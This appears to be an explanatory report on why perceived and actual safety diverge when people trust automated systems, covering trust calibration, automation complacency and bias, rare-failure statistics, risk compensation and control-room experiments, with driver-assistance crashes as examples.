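# When perceived safety and actual safety diverge in human trust of automated systems

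## Perceived safety, actual safety and trust

People often misjudge how safe automated systems are. Some rely on a machine for a job it cannot do, and others refuse to use one that would have protected them. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and technical systems work together, have examined both errors for decades, first in cockpits, ships and factories and more recently in cars and AI software.

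In July 2026 Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers football team, was driving at 20 miles per hour on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and turned round to find it. His car veered into oncoming traffic and hit another car. He said afterwards that at that speed on Autopilot "I obviously have zero worries" (NBC Sports, *Kyle Shanahan says his Tesla was on autopilot before accident*, 2026).

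DeMattia reports in *It's Always Your Fault* that Shanahan broke his nose, three ribs and a hand. The other driver was unhurt. Shanahan had used Autopilot for nine years. In August he said he did not yet know whether it had malfunctioned or he had accidentally disengaged it as he turned. (Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* says he wrongly assumed the system was on, which goes further than his quoted words.) If Autopilot stopped steering properly without a warning or other visible sign, it failed silently, and he had expected more of the system than it could do. If he disengaged it, the quality of its steering had nothing to do with the crash, and his mistake was mode confusion, a wrong belief about which functions the automation is currently performing. Crash investigators have found mode confusion in other cases.

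### Four things that can change separately

Perceived safety is how safe a person feels, or judges themselves to be, when using or encountering an automated system. The person may be a driver, a passenger or a pedestrian. Actual safety is the rate and severity of harm in use, measured for the machine and its human supervisor together.

The review *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) provides the standard definition of trust, "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual is uncertain and exposed to harm. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system act or following its output.

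Lee and See distinguished trust from reliance because earlier writers had used "trust" for an expectation, for a willingness to be vulnerable, and even for the state of being vulnerable. They used a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this framework, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and many other factors can affect whether one leads to the other. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on isn't worth the effort. Workload and the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand also affect reliance.

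Suppose a commuter's car steers and brakes while she watches the road. A software update makes the ride smoother but changes nothing else, so she feels safer although her actual safety is the same. A later update makes the car slower to recognise a stopped truck. She doesn't notice, so her actual safety falls while her perceived safety, her trust and her use of the system stay the same. When she reads about the problem, she trusts the system less, but she has always braked for stopped traffic herself, so she feels no less safe and drives no differently. One tiring evening she switches the system on for a stretch of road that she normally drives by hand and that she and the car handle equally well, so only her reliance changes. In practice, these factors rarely change one at a time, and a change in reliance usually changes actual safety too.

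### When trust is appropriate

People can trust automation too much or too little. Lee and See ask how well trust matches what the automation can do, and they describe this match by its calibration, resolution and specificity.

Calibration is the correspondence between a person's trust and the system's actual capability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds that capability. Lee and See's examples are the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it crashed the aircraft, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Trust that falls short of the system's capability is what Lee and See call distrust and many later writers call undertrust. Their example is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

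Resolution is how far trust changes when capability changes. When resolution is low, trust that is well calibrated on average can still be dangerously high in particular places. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driving system copes with 99 percent of situations on motorways and 60 percent in town, while a driver expects 85 percent on motorways and 80 percent in town. If she divides her time evenly between the two, her average expectation is within about three points of the truth. But her trust varies by only 5 points while the system's capability varies by 39, so she trusts it too little on motorways and far too much in town.

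The idea of resolution goes back to work by Cohen and colleagues in 1998. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) credits Lee and See with the first conceptual model to combine resolution with calibration and capability.

Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to a particular function or moment. With high functional specificity, a driver trusts lane-keeping and emergency braking each according to how well it works. With high temporal specificity, her trust also changes with the system's capability, falling when low sun blinds the cameras and recovering when the road turns away from the sun. Trust can be specific but have poor resolution, as when a driver knows that rain makes the system worse but lowers her trust far too little when it rains. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) applies the same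 vocabulary to AI programming tools, where a developer might reasonably trust an assistant with routine code but not with the part that checks passwords.

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) cites a stricter condition, under which trust is appropriate only if the system's trustworthiness *causes* it. This excludes trust that matches a system's trustworthiness by luck. For example, a person who places the same high trust in every machine is well calibrated when she uses a good one, but she would have trusted a bad one just as much.

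Lee and See name three kinds of information that could make trust follow a system's capability. Performance is what the automation does, including its record so far. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the present use falls within what they intended. Trust that depends on only one of these tends to be volatile, and can leave people unaware of the system's limits. For example, a driver who knows only that her car has driven safely so far cannot tell which roads it cannot handle. If she also knows that it steers by painted lane markings, she can predict trouble where the paint has worn off.

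### Misuse, disuse and failures of checking

Parasuraman and Riley had already named the corresponding behaviours in 1997. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation.

They attribute much disuse to false alarms, and to designers who ignore how rare the danger is when they set an alarm's sensitivity. For example, a hazard might occur on one trip in 1,000, and a warning system might catch 99 percent of hazards and sound falsely on 1 percent of ordinary trips. Over 100,000 trips, it would give 99 real warnings and 999 false ones. A driver who switches it off after the tenth false warning is responding sensibly to her experience, but she also loses the system's protection against real hazards.

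Parasuraman and Riley add a third failure, abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effects on the people around it. The operator is left with whatever tasks the machine does not do. Abuse can produce both misuse and disuse, so neither can be assumed to be solely the user's fault.

Overtrust is not the same as misuse, nor is undertrust the same as disuse. Lee and See write only that overtrust *may* lead to misuse. An exhausted driver can stop watching the road without thinking highly of the car, and a driver who enjoys driving may leave an excellent system off. The literature uses these terms loosely. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of work on AI systems and the explanations they give, uses "overtrust" to mean relying on a system when it would be wrong to do so. The survey also observes that research on explanations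 has focused mostly on disuse and neglected overtrust.

Two forms of misuse are automation complacency and automation bias. Automation complacency is checking an automated system too little, and so noticing its failures late or missing them. A nurse who stops looking at the patient because the monitor is quiet is complacent. Journalists often use the term for a belief that the system can handle anything, but that belief and the lapse in checking can occur separately, and laboratory researchers have mostly studied the lapse. Automation bias is following a system's wrong advice, or failing to act because it gave none. Doctors show this bias if they examine a scan themselves and see a shadow, but pass the scan as healthy because the software flagged nothing.

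### Why a reliable machine is not the same as a safe one

When a person supervises a machine, harm depends on both. Let *e* be the rate at which the machine makes dangerous errors, *c* the share of those errors that the supervisor catches in time, and *w* the rate of harm that the supervisor causes by intervening wrongly. If every uncaught error does harm, the total rate is

*h* = *e* × (1 − *c*) + *w*

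A hypothetical car makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles, and its driver catches 99 in 100 of them. Ignoring *w*, the pair has one harmful event per million miles. Engineers then make the car five times more reliable, with one error every 50,000 miles, but the driver, with less to do, now catches only 90 in 100. The pair now has one harmful event every 500,000 miles, twice the earlier rate. In general, a better machine makes the pair safer only if the share of missed errors grows by a smaller factor than the machine's error rate shrinks. *My Self-Driving Car Crash* (Krikorian, 2026) makes the same point from experience, arguing that near-perfect performance can wear down a driver's vigilance. Experiments are needed to determine whether vigilance really falls that far.

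The term *w* is not negligible either. In June 2026 a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable driving system, and then manually overrode it, according to *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026), an Associated Press article, reports that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. The software was apparently not at fault, but it did not protect the people in the house.

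How much the supervisor matters depends on the division of work, which engineers grade on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, or partial automation, the system steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road and remain responsible. Autopilot is a Level 2 system. So is Full Self-Driving, despite its name, and TechSpot contrasts it with the cars of the robotaxi company Waymo, which work at Level 4. A Level 4 or driverless system drives without a human supervisor within set limits of place and conditions; Waymo's cars keep to areas that the company has mapped. (At Level 3 the car drives itself some of the time and may call the driver back.)

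A Level 2 system that rarely makes errors is still Level 2, because the level reflects its designers' reliance on a person to catch the remaining errors, not its quality. To keep *c* high, many cars therefore have a driver monitoring system, which uses sensors and software to judge whether the driver is attentive and issues warnings if not. In a Level 4 car the passenger can sleep, so the system's own error rate must be acceptable without the passenger's help.

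AI software divides similarly into assistants and agents. An AI assistant gives answers or advice, and a person decides what to do with them. An AI agent also takes actions, such as editing files or sending messages, so its errors can cause harm before anyone checks its work. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that successful deployment depends on the AI system and its operators together. A test of the model alone measures *e* but not what the operator adds or fails to catch.

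### How researchers measure the gap

Rating scales are the cheapest way to measure perceived safety and trust. Researchers ask people how safe they feel or how far they trust a system, often on a scale from 1 to 7. The answers are good at showing change, such as a fall in trust after a failure. They are much worse at showing whether trust is too high, because nobody knows what level of capability a 5 out of 7 corresponds to. Lee and See's diagonal requires trust and capability to be measured in the same unit, which most questionnaires don't do. Asking for a prediction helps because researchers can check it. If a driver expects to intervene twice in the next 100 trips, they can count how often the driver actually does. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) points out that most tools for measuring trust depend on context. A score from a cockpit and a score from a chatbot may not be comparable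 at all.

Researchers can measure reliance without a questionnaire by recording where drivers look, how quickly they take over, or how often people accept a system's advice. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017) argues that designers should aim to calibrate this behaviour rather than trust itself, since the two can differ. But behaviour has many causes, and a driver who looks down may trust the car or may be looking for a phone she dropped.

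A count of how often people agree with a system is especially misleading on its own. Suppose a system gives correct advice in 80 cases out of 100. One doctor follows exactly those 80 recommendations. Another follows 80 at random, accepting on average 64 correct ones and 16 wrong ones. Both have an agreement rate of 80 percent, but only the first can tell good advice from bad. Researchers have to count how often people follow correct and incorrect advice separately to see the difference. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* notes that studies have used such agreement counts to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, although the two are different concepts.

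Outcomes such as crashes, injuries, wrong diagnoses or lost files are the only direct measure of actual safety. Serious harm is rare, so this evidence accumulates slowly and one person's record is almost uninformative. Outcomes also depend on factors other than the automation, such as which roads people use it on and who chooses to buy it. Outcome counts alone don't measure what people felt or believed.

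The measures can therefore give different results without any of them being wrong. A questionnaire after the journey measures general opinion, a camera records what the driver did in a particular second, and a crash depends on bad luck as well as inattention. If the oncoming lane in Palo Alto had been empty, Shanahan would have trusted Autopilot just as much and still turned round, but there would have been no crash.

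## Why trouble-free experience misleads people about rare failures

Kyle Shanahan had used Autopilot for nine years when he turned round to look for his phone. Nine years of use feels like strong evidence of safety, and for common faults it is. If a car drifts out of its lane every few miles, its driver will notice on the first afternoon. But if a failure happens once in tens of thousands of miles, most drivers can go a long time without experiencing it, so their clean records are very weak evidence that it won't happen.

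### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose that a system has the same chance *p* of failing on every trip, and that one trip doesn't affect the next. The chance of *n* trips in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5 percent and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

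*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* trials with no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate *p* is about 3/*n*. This approximation, called the rule of three, works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to use it when reporting series of keyhole operations without a death or complication, and recommended it for *n* above 30. A surgeon with 100 clean operations can rule out a complication rate above roughly 3 percent, but can't show that the rate is as low as one in 1,000, if that is the acceptable limit.

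The rule applies to miles as well as operations. After 10,000 miles without a failure, a driver can rule out that her car fails more often than about once in 3,300 miles, but not that it fails once in 5,000.

Suppose a system fails once in 50,000 miles on average. Over 10,000 miles, the expected number of failures is 0.2, and the chance of seeing none is e^−0.2, or 82 percent. Out of 1,000 drivers, about 819 will have the same perfect record they would have if the car never failed. If one of them began by thinking it equally likely that her car fails once in 50,000 miles or once in a million, her 10,000 failure-free miles should raise her confidence in the lower failure rate from 50 percent to only 55 percent.

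The other 181 drivers have each seen at least one failure. If they judge the system by their own records alone, they will think it fails at least five times as often as it does. So the same car can leave most of its drivers too confident and a minority too wary, even though they all remember their experience correctly.

A system's real-world record also looks better than it should, because drivers don't notice every failure. A car that has stopped recognising parked trucks still drives normally on a road without any.

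The rule of three uses only the failure-free record. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should also use whatever else they know about the event, and that a deliberately cautious bound can backfire when someone uses it in a later decision. A driver may reasonably be more confident than 3/*n* suggests if they know how the manufacturer tested the system, or less confident if they know of a weakness.

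### Why a fleet needs so many miles

Pooling many drivers' records helps, but less than one might expect for the worst outcomes. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, uses the exact form of the same calculation. If *R* is the chance of completing a mile without a failure, *n* failure-free miles give a confidence level of *C* = 1 − *R*^*n*. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. An autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it does no worse, a distance that would take one person 27,500 years at 10,000 miles a year.

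That is the easy case because it assumes that nothing goes wrong. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet would have to drive to measure its failure rate to within 20 percent, and how far it would have to drive to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real 20 percent improvement over human drivers.

| What the fleet must show, at 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
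|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20 percent, if that is about the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20 percent better than human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles. Robotaxi fleets are now much larger, so they would need fewer years to drive the same distance. The table also shows why fleets can provide good evidence about ordinary crashes long before they can provide much evidence about deaths.

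Even these figures are optimistic in one respect, because Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as a known constant, although people underreport crashes and the American death rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. The figures may be too strict in another respect. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, a safety researcher objected that the calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. He argued that engineers always take precautions when developing a vehicle, so the useful question is how much crash-free driving adds to the confidence they already had. Even then, he wrote, strong claims remain hard to prove, and the answer depends heavily on the starting confidence.

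### How people weigh what they have seen

Drivers judge risk without calculating upper bounds. Psychologists have studied how people do this by comparing the choices people make when told the odds with the choices people make after trying the options themselves.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), gave 100 students choices between pairs of gambles. Half read the odds on a screen. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to sample its payoffs before making one choice for real money. The problem closest to a safety decision offered either a certain loss of 3 points or a 10 percent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Only 36 percent of the students who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 72 percent of those who sampled the buttons.

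The students' samples explain much of this. Across the six problems, the median student stopped after 15 presses, and 78 percent saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, 12 of the 25 students who sampled saw the loss less often than expected. All 12 took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13.

Small samples only partly explain why people choose differently when they learn the odds from experience than when they read a description of them. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of the difference, but some of it remained in cases with almost no sampling error.

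Trouble-free experience can mislead people even when they know the odds. Erev's *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* reports an experiment in which people chose repeatedly between a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, with the odds always in view. They took the gamble 49 percent of the time before seeing any results, and 65 percent of the time after seeing the results of a few rounds, as if they believed "it won't happen to me". A driver who has read in the manual that her car may fail to detect stationary vehicles could easily come to discount that warning after a year without incident.

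How long a bad experience affects later choices is less clear. Hertwig and colleagues found that the second half of a student's samples predicted 75 percent of final choices and the first half only 59 percent, which suggests that recent outcomes count for more. But Erev describes repeated-choice experiments in which people were least likely to avoid the gamble three rounds after a rare loss and most likely 11 to 16 rounds after it, a pattern that a simple fading of memory can't produce.

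These experiments used games for small sums, and the rarest outcome in the 2004 study had a probability of 2.5 percent, far higher than the chance of a dangerous failure on any one drive. A near-crash is also more memorable than losing 32 points. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people give rare outcomes too little weight after learning from experience, but poor evidence of how large that error is on the road.

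Frequent, visible faults show drivers that an automated system needs watching, and a better system gives them fewer of these reminders. Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022), in *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, had 30 people drive a Toyota Corolla whose steering support could not hold the lane without the driver's help. The drivers overruled it 3.1 times a minute. Afterwards they said they would watch the road as much as in manual driving, or slightly more.

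### The supervisor of a machine that rarely fails

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the resulting problem in factories and cockpits. Engineers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the operator to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to both jobs.

"Ironies of Automation" cites vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks, and operators won't check equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring operators to keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

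Taking over is harder still. Skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice. Operators also need time to work out what a plant is doing, and those who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to do so. Someone taking over in an emergency doesn't have that time, and the situation is already abnormal. The automation may also have hidden the trouble by correcting for it until it no longer could, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

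Her paper is an argument from earlier research and industrial practice, with no experiment of its own, and "humanly impossible" is stronger than it needs to be. It is enough that people miss more failures when failures are rare. If *f* is the machine's failure rate and *m* is the share of failures that its supervisor misses, the formula for the pair's rate of harm shortens, without the term for wrong interventions, to

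*h* = *f* × *m*

If a car fails once every 1,000 miles and its driver misses 1 percent of the failures, harm occurs once every 100,000 miles. If the car becomes ten times more reliable but the driver then misses 20 percent of failures, harm occurs twice as often, once every 50,000 miles.

But the damage from lost vigilance has a limit, because *m*, the share of failures the person misses, can't exceed 1. Someone who misses 1 percent of failures can become at most 100 times worse, so lost vigilance can cancel at most a hundredfold improvement in the machine. In general, the limit is 1/*m*, using the value of *m* from before the improvement. In the example, any car that fails less than once in 100,000 miles is safer than the original car and driver together, even if its driver is asleep. The dangerous cars are those reliable enough that the driver stops paying attention but still too unreliable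 to be safe without her.

How much a supervisor's inattention can offset improvements in the machine also depends on how many failures she caught to begin with. If she already missed half of them, inattention can at most double the share she misses, so the pair becomes safer whenever the machine's failure rate falls by more than half. An attentive test driver misses few failures at first, so inattention could cancel a much larger improvement.

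The analysis so far covers the number of harmful events, not their severity. If drivers respond to a better system by using it at higher speeds, each missed failure may do more damage, so the limit no longer guarantees that total harm falls.

### When checking less is reasonable

So far, reduced checking has looked like a weakness. It can also be a sensible decision. Checking costs time and effort, and it's worth doing only if the expected loss that it avoids is greater than its cost:

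*p* × *L* > *k*

Here *p* is the chance that a check catches a failure that would otherwise do harm, *L* is the loss from that failure, and *k* is the cost of the check.

In an invented example, a missed failure costs $50,000 on average, watching the road catches nearly all failures, and a driver would pay $1 to have her attention free for a mile. If the car fails once in 1,000 miles, she should watch, because watching saves her almost $50 per mile on average. If it fails once in 100,000 miles, watching saves only about 50 cents per mile, so she should do something else. She should also stop watching at one failure in 60,000 miles, even though the unwatched car then does more harm per mile than the less reliable car did when she watched it, which leaves her less safe but better off by her own accounting.

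Some researchers dislike the word "complacency". Aerossurance's aviation-safety article *Complacency* quotes Moray and Inagaki, who wrote in 2000 that using the word blames the operator for missing a signal when the behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". The aviation-safety site SKYbrary describes a related objection, that a missed signal does not by itself prove complacency. An investigator would also have to show that the operator checked less often than was optimal, and the optimal rate is very hard to determine.

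*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tried to work out the best pattern of checking for a flight simulation in which people did several tasks, one of them automated. In this model, the best pattern didn't depend on how reliable the automation was, so the simple rule above doesn't fit every setting. People with constantly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the model's optimum, but their monitoring improved with time, whereas growing complacency should have made it worse.

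The objection to the word is a good one, but as a defence of checking less, the argument leaves out a lot. One omission is harm to other people. If the car fails once in 40,000 miles, watching for a mile saves $1.25 in total, but if half of the loss would fall on other road users, the driver's own share is about 62 cents and she stops watching. She also has to know the failure rate. If the true rate is one in 10,000 miles, watching is worth $5 a mile, yet 37 percent of drivers will get through their first 10,000 miles without a failure and may decide that watching is worth nothing. Once they stop watching, they also miss the small errors that could have corrected that belief. Finally, the rule works only if people can switch on their attention whenever it is worthwhile, and Bainbridge gives good reasons to doubt that they can.

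People can reach the same conclusion on far less evidence. Aerossurance describes a near miss on a British railway in 2015. The track team had already walked back from their work once that day with trains still running, and because nothing happened, they assumed it would be fine to do it again after lunch. They all later agreed that complacency was a factor. Statistically, one safe walk rules out only a failure rate above 95 percent.

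### Spending the safety gain

People may also take more risk because a safety measure works. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had offset the benefit of compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously. The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further, proposing in his theory of risk homeostasis that people adjust their behaviour to keep risk at the level they are willing to accept. If he is right, a technical improvement will not make people safer in the long run unless it also changes that level.

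Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, proposed a simple way to compare such claims. Write *b* for the behavioural response:

actual safety change = (1 + *b*) × expected safety change

If nobody changes their behaviour, *b* is 0. If people use up the whole safety gain, as Wilde's theory implies, *b* is −1, and if it falls below −1, the measure reduces safety. Evans estimated *b* for compulsory seat belts at between −0.1 and 0.2, so drivers compensated very little or may have become more careful. In his test-track experiment with Herman, a car with stronger acceleration gave drivers an extra 0.50 seconds of margin when crossing in front of traffic. They used up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting shorter gaps, which makes *b* about −0.74.

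In the best-known test of Wilde's theory, researchers in Munich randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes. Random assignment matters because riskier drivers may choose cars with better brakes. An earlier analysis of crashes had predicted that the brakes would prevent 10 to 15 percent of severe crashes. Drivers with anti-lock brakes had fewer crashes of some kinds and more of others, and the total did not change. Evans points out that the extra crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented, so compensation was probably only partial, with total harm falling by less than the engineers had expected.

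Later American data also suggest that drivers do not fully offset safety improvements by taking more risks. Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, a US government evaluation, found that anti-lock brakes reduced all crashes by 6 percent in cars and 8 percent in light trucks and vans. The effect on fatal crashes was close to zero, because a 9 percent rise in cars' fatal run-off-road crashes offset reductions in other fatal crashes. Riskier driving might explain the rise, but Kahane and Dang had no convincing explanation. Electronic stability control, which helps a driver keep control in a skid, cut cars' fatal run-off-road crashes by an estimated 36 percent. If drivers always returned to their old level of risk, they would have cancelled that gain too. Schleinitz and colleagues (2018) recorded 76 cyclists on their ordinary rides and found that helmet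 use was not significantly related to speed, although cyclists can take risks in other ways.

Someone who knowingly compensates for better brakes by driving faster may still judge her safety correctly. Perceived and actual safety diverge when people give up more safety than they have gained. *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, a summary of the Munich research, lists among the taxi drivers' responses inattentive driving because they felt safer, and overestimating their safety in certain conditions. Evans describes a five-year comparison of 400 painted pedestrian crossings with 400 unpainted ones. Relative to the number of people crossing, drivers hit about twice as many pedestrians on the painted ones. He suggests that the paint made pedestrians feel safer although approaching drivers were no more careful.

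## Laboratory experiments on people supervising automation

Since the early 1990s, psychologists have tested whether people stop checking a machine that rarely surprises them. They give participants an automated system to supervise, make it fail, and count how many of the failures the participants catch.

### Checking less when there is other work to do

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer in four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand. An automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions but missed some, which the participants had to catch. For some participants, the routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) stayed constantly high or constantly low. For the others, it switched between low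 and high every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. Some people in the constant group had automation that was consistently poor, so a good record may not be the whole explanation. Unchanging performance may make people less vigilant even when it is mediocre.

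When watching the systems was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference. They most likely missed failures in the fuller task because their attention had gone to steering and fuel. This result is more hopeful than Bainbridge's claim that nobody can watch a quiet display for much more than half an hour, although this display wasn't very quiet, because the researchers had to plant enough failures to measure how many people caught. It is also only mildly hopeful for drivers, since much of the appeal of automation is that it frees them to do something else.

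Someone with three tasks may steer better by checking the gauges less often, so the experiment doesn't show that people in the constant condition checked them too little.

### Missing what the aid misses, and doing what it wrongly recommends

An aid that gives advice can also lead people to do things they wouldn't otherwise do. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, measured this by comparing people with and without such an aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that the participants were 80 student volunteers on a basic flight simulator. Half had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended decisions.

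The students without the aid did better at monitoring. Those who had it made errors of omission, missing events that the aid failed to announce. They also made errors of commission, following its wrong recommendations even though these contradicted their training and the correct instruments in front of them.

How much this matters for safety depends on how often the aid is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 events occur on a flight and the aid announces 94 of them. People without the aid notice 93 of the 100, while people with it notice all 94 announced events but only three of the other six. The aided group does far worse on those six events, noticing 50 percent against 93 percent for the unaided group, but it misses three events in total while the unaided group misses seven. An experiment that concentrates on an aid's failures therefore can't show by itself that people would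 be safer without the aid, even if it shows that automation bias exists.

Aviation Today took the result as a warning about modern cockpits. The volunteers were students, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, gives little reason to expect professional pilots to do better. It reports complacency in experts as well as novices, and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias also affects experts, and teams as well as individuals, and the review concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

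The review treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of where people direct their attention. A person with several tasks takes attention away from the one the machine seems to be handling. She shows complacency if she isn't looking when the machine misses something. She shows automation bias if the machine gives wrong advice and she doesn't look up the readings that contradict it, or looks at them without taking them in. This would explain why telling people to be careful does so little, since they still have the same limited attention to divide among the same tasks.

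The strong conclusion that automation bias "cannot be prevented" does not rule out reducing it. Training that halved the number of errors, for example, would still be well worth having.

### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Automated systems differ in how much of a job they take over. In a hospital, a simple system might only draw attention to abnormal readings. More advanced ones might combine the readings into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or give the treatment themselves through an infusion pump. The degree of automation rises as the machine takes on later steps or leaves the person less control within a step.

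In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the view that a higher degree of automation helps more when it works and hurts more when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

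For each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the versions of the system by degree of automation and again by the results people achieved. It measured the agreement between the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is +1 if they match perfectly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. One outcome was situation awareness, which roughly means knowing what the system and its surroundings are doing at the moment.

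| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |

The direction of the results fits the lumberjack effect, but the evidence on breakdowns is mixed. Of the nine experiments that measured how well people took over when the automation failed, five found that they did worse with more automated systems, three found practically no relation, and one found the opposite. The figures also compare rankings, so they show the direction of an effect but not its size, which determines whether a better machine makes the person and machine together safer.

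The pattern was much stronger in six experiments that spanned the boundary between automation that helps people understand a situation and automation that chooses what to do about it. In these, the average correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The meta-analysis therefore recommends that designers who worry about breakdowns keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions. But only two of the six experiments supplied a result for performance after a breakdown, so the evidence for this advice is much weaker than the correlation makes it look. The advice is still plausible, because people have to keep track of a situation to choose actions themselves, but may approve a machine's choices without doing so.

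### The dispute over realistic control rooms

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments, and many of the tasks were simple. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the same predictions on licensed operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews worked through four scenarios with a computerised procedure system, which did a different share of the work in each one.

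In every scenario, the crew spent about half an hour testing the valves that relieve pressure in the plant, and one valve stuck open. The crew was supposed to close a second valve that blocked the same line. A further disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown forced the crew to deal with the stuck valve again. The degree of automation had no detectable effect on how well they handled it or on their workload. Situation awareness rose with more automation, contrary to the prediction.

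Wickens and colleagues replied that the study should have tested a failure of the automation. Instead, a valve broke while the procedure system kept working, and it would be no surprise if a more capable system helped people deal with a broken valve. They also questioned the measure of awareness. Operators had rated how important various plant readings were, but an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether crews traded routine performance against performance during a failure. The operators' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect, since they felt more out of the loop as automation increased.

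Wickens and colleagues also thought that eight crews might be too few. A rough calculation suggests that, with eight crews, a simple comparison of two conditions would detect a difference of half a standard deviation only about 23 percent of the time. Jamieson and Skraaning responded by adding equivalent data from two more scenarios, but the effects on response time and task performance were still far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.78 and 0.70). They gave the operators' ratings little weight because unfamiliar equipment could also have made people feel out of the loop.

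The stuck-valve scenario was realistic, because real accidents often begin when a sensor or component fails underneath automation that is working as designed. But it tells us little about what happens when the automation itself gives a wrong instruction. Each crew also met a stuck valve four times, so the later ones can hardly have been a surprise, although Jamieson and Skraaning report that crews still differed widely in whether and when they found the solution.

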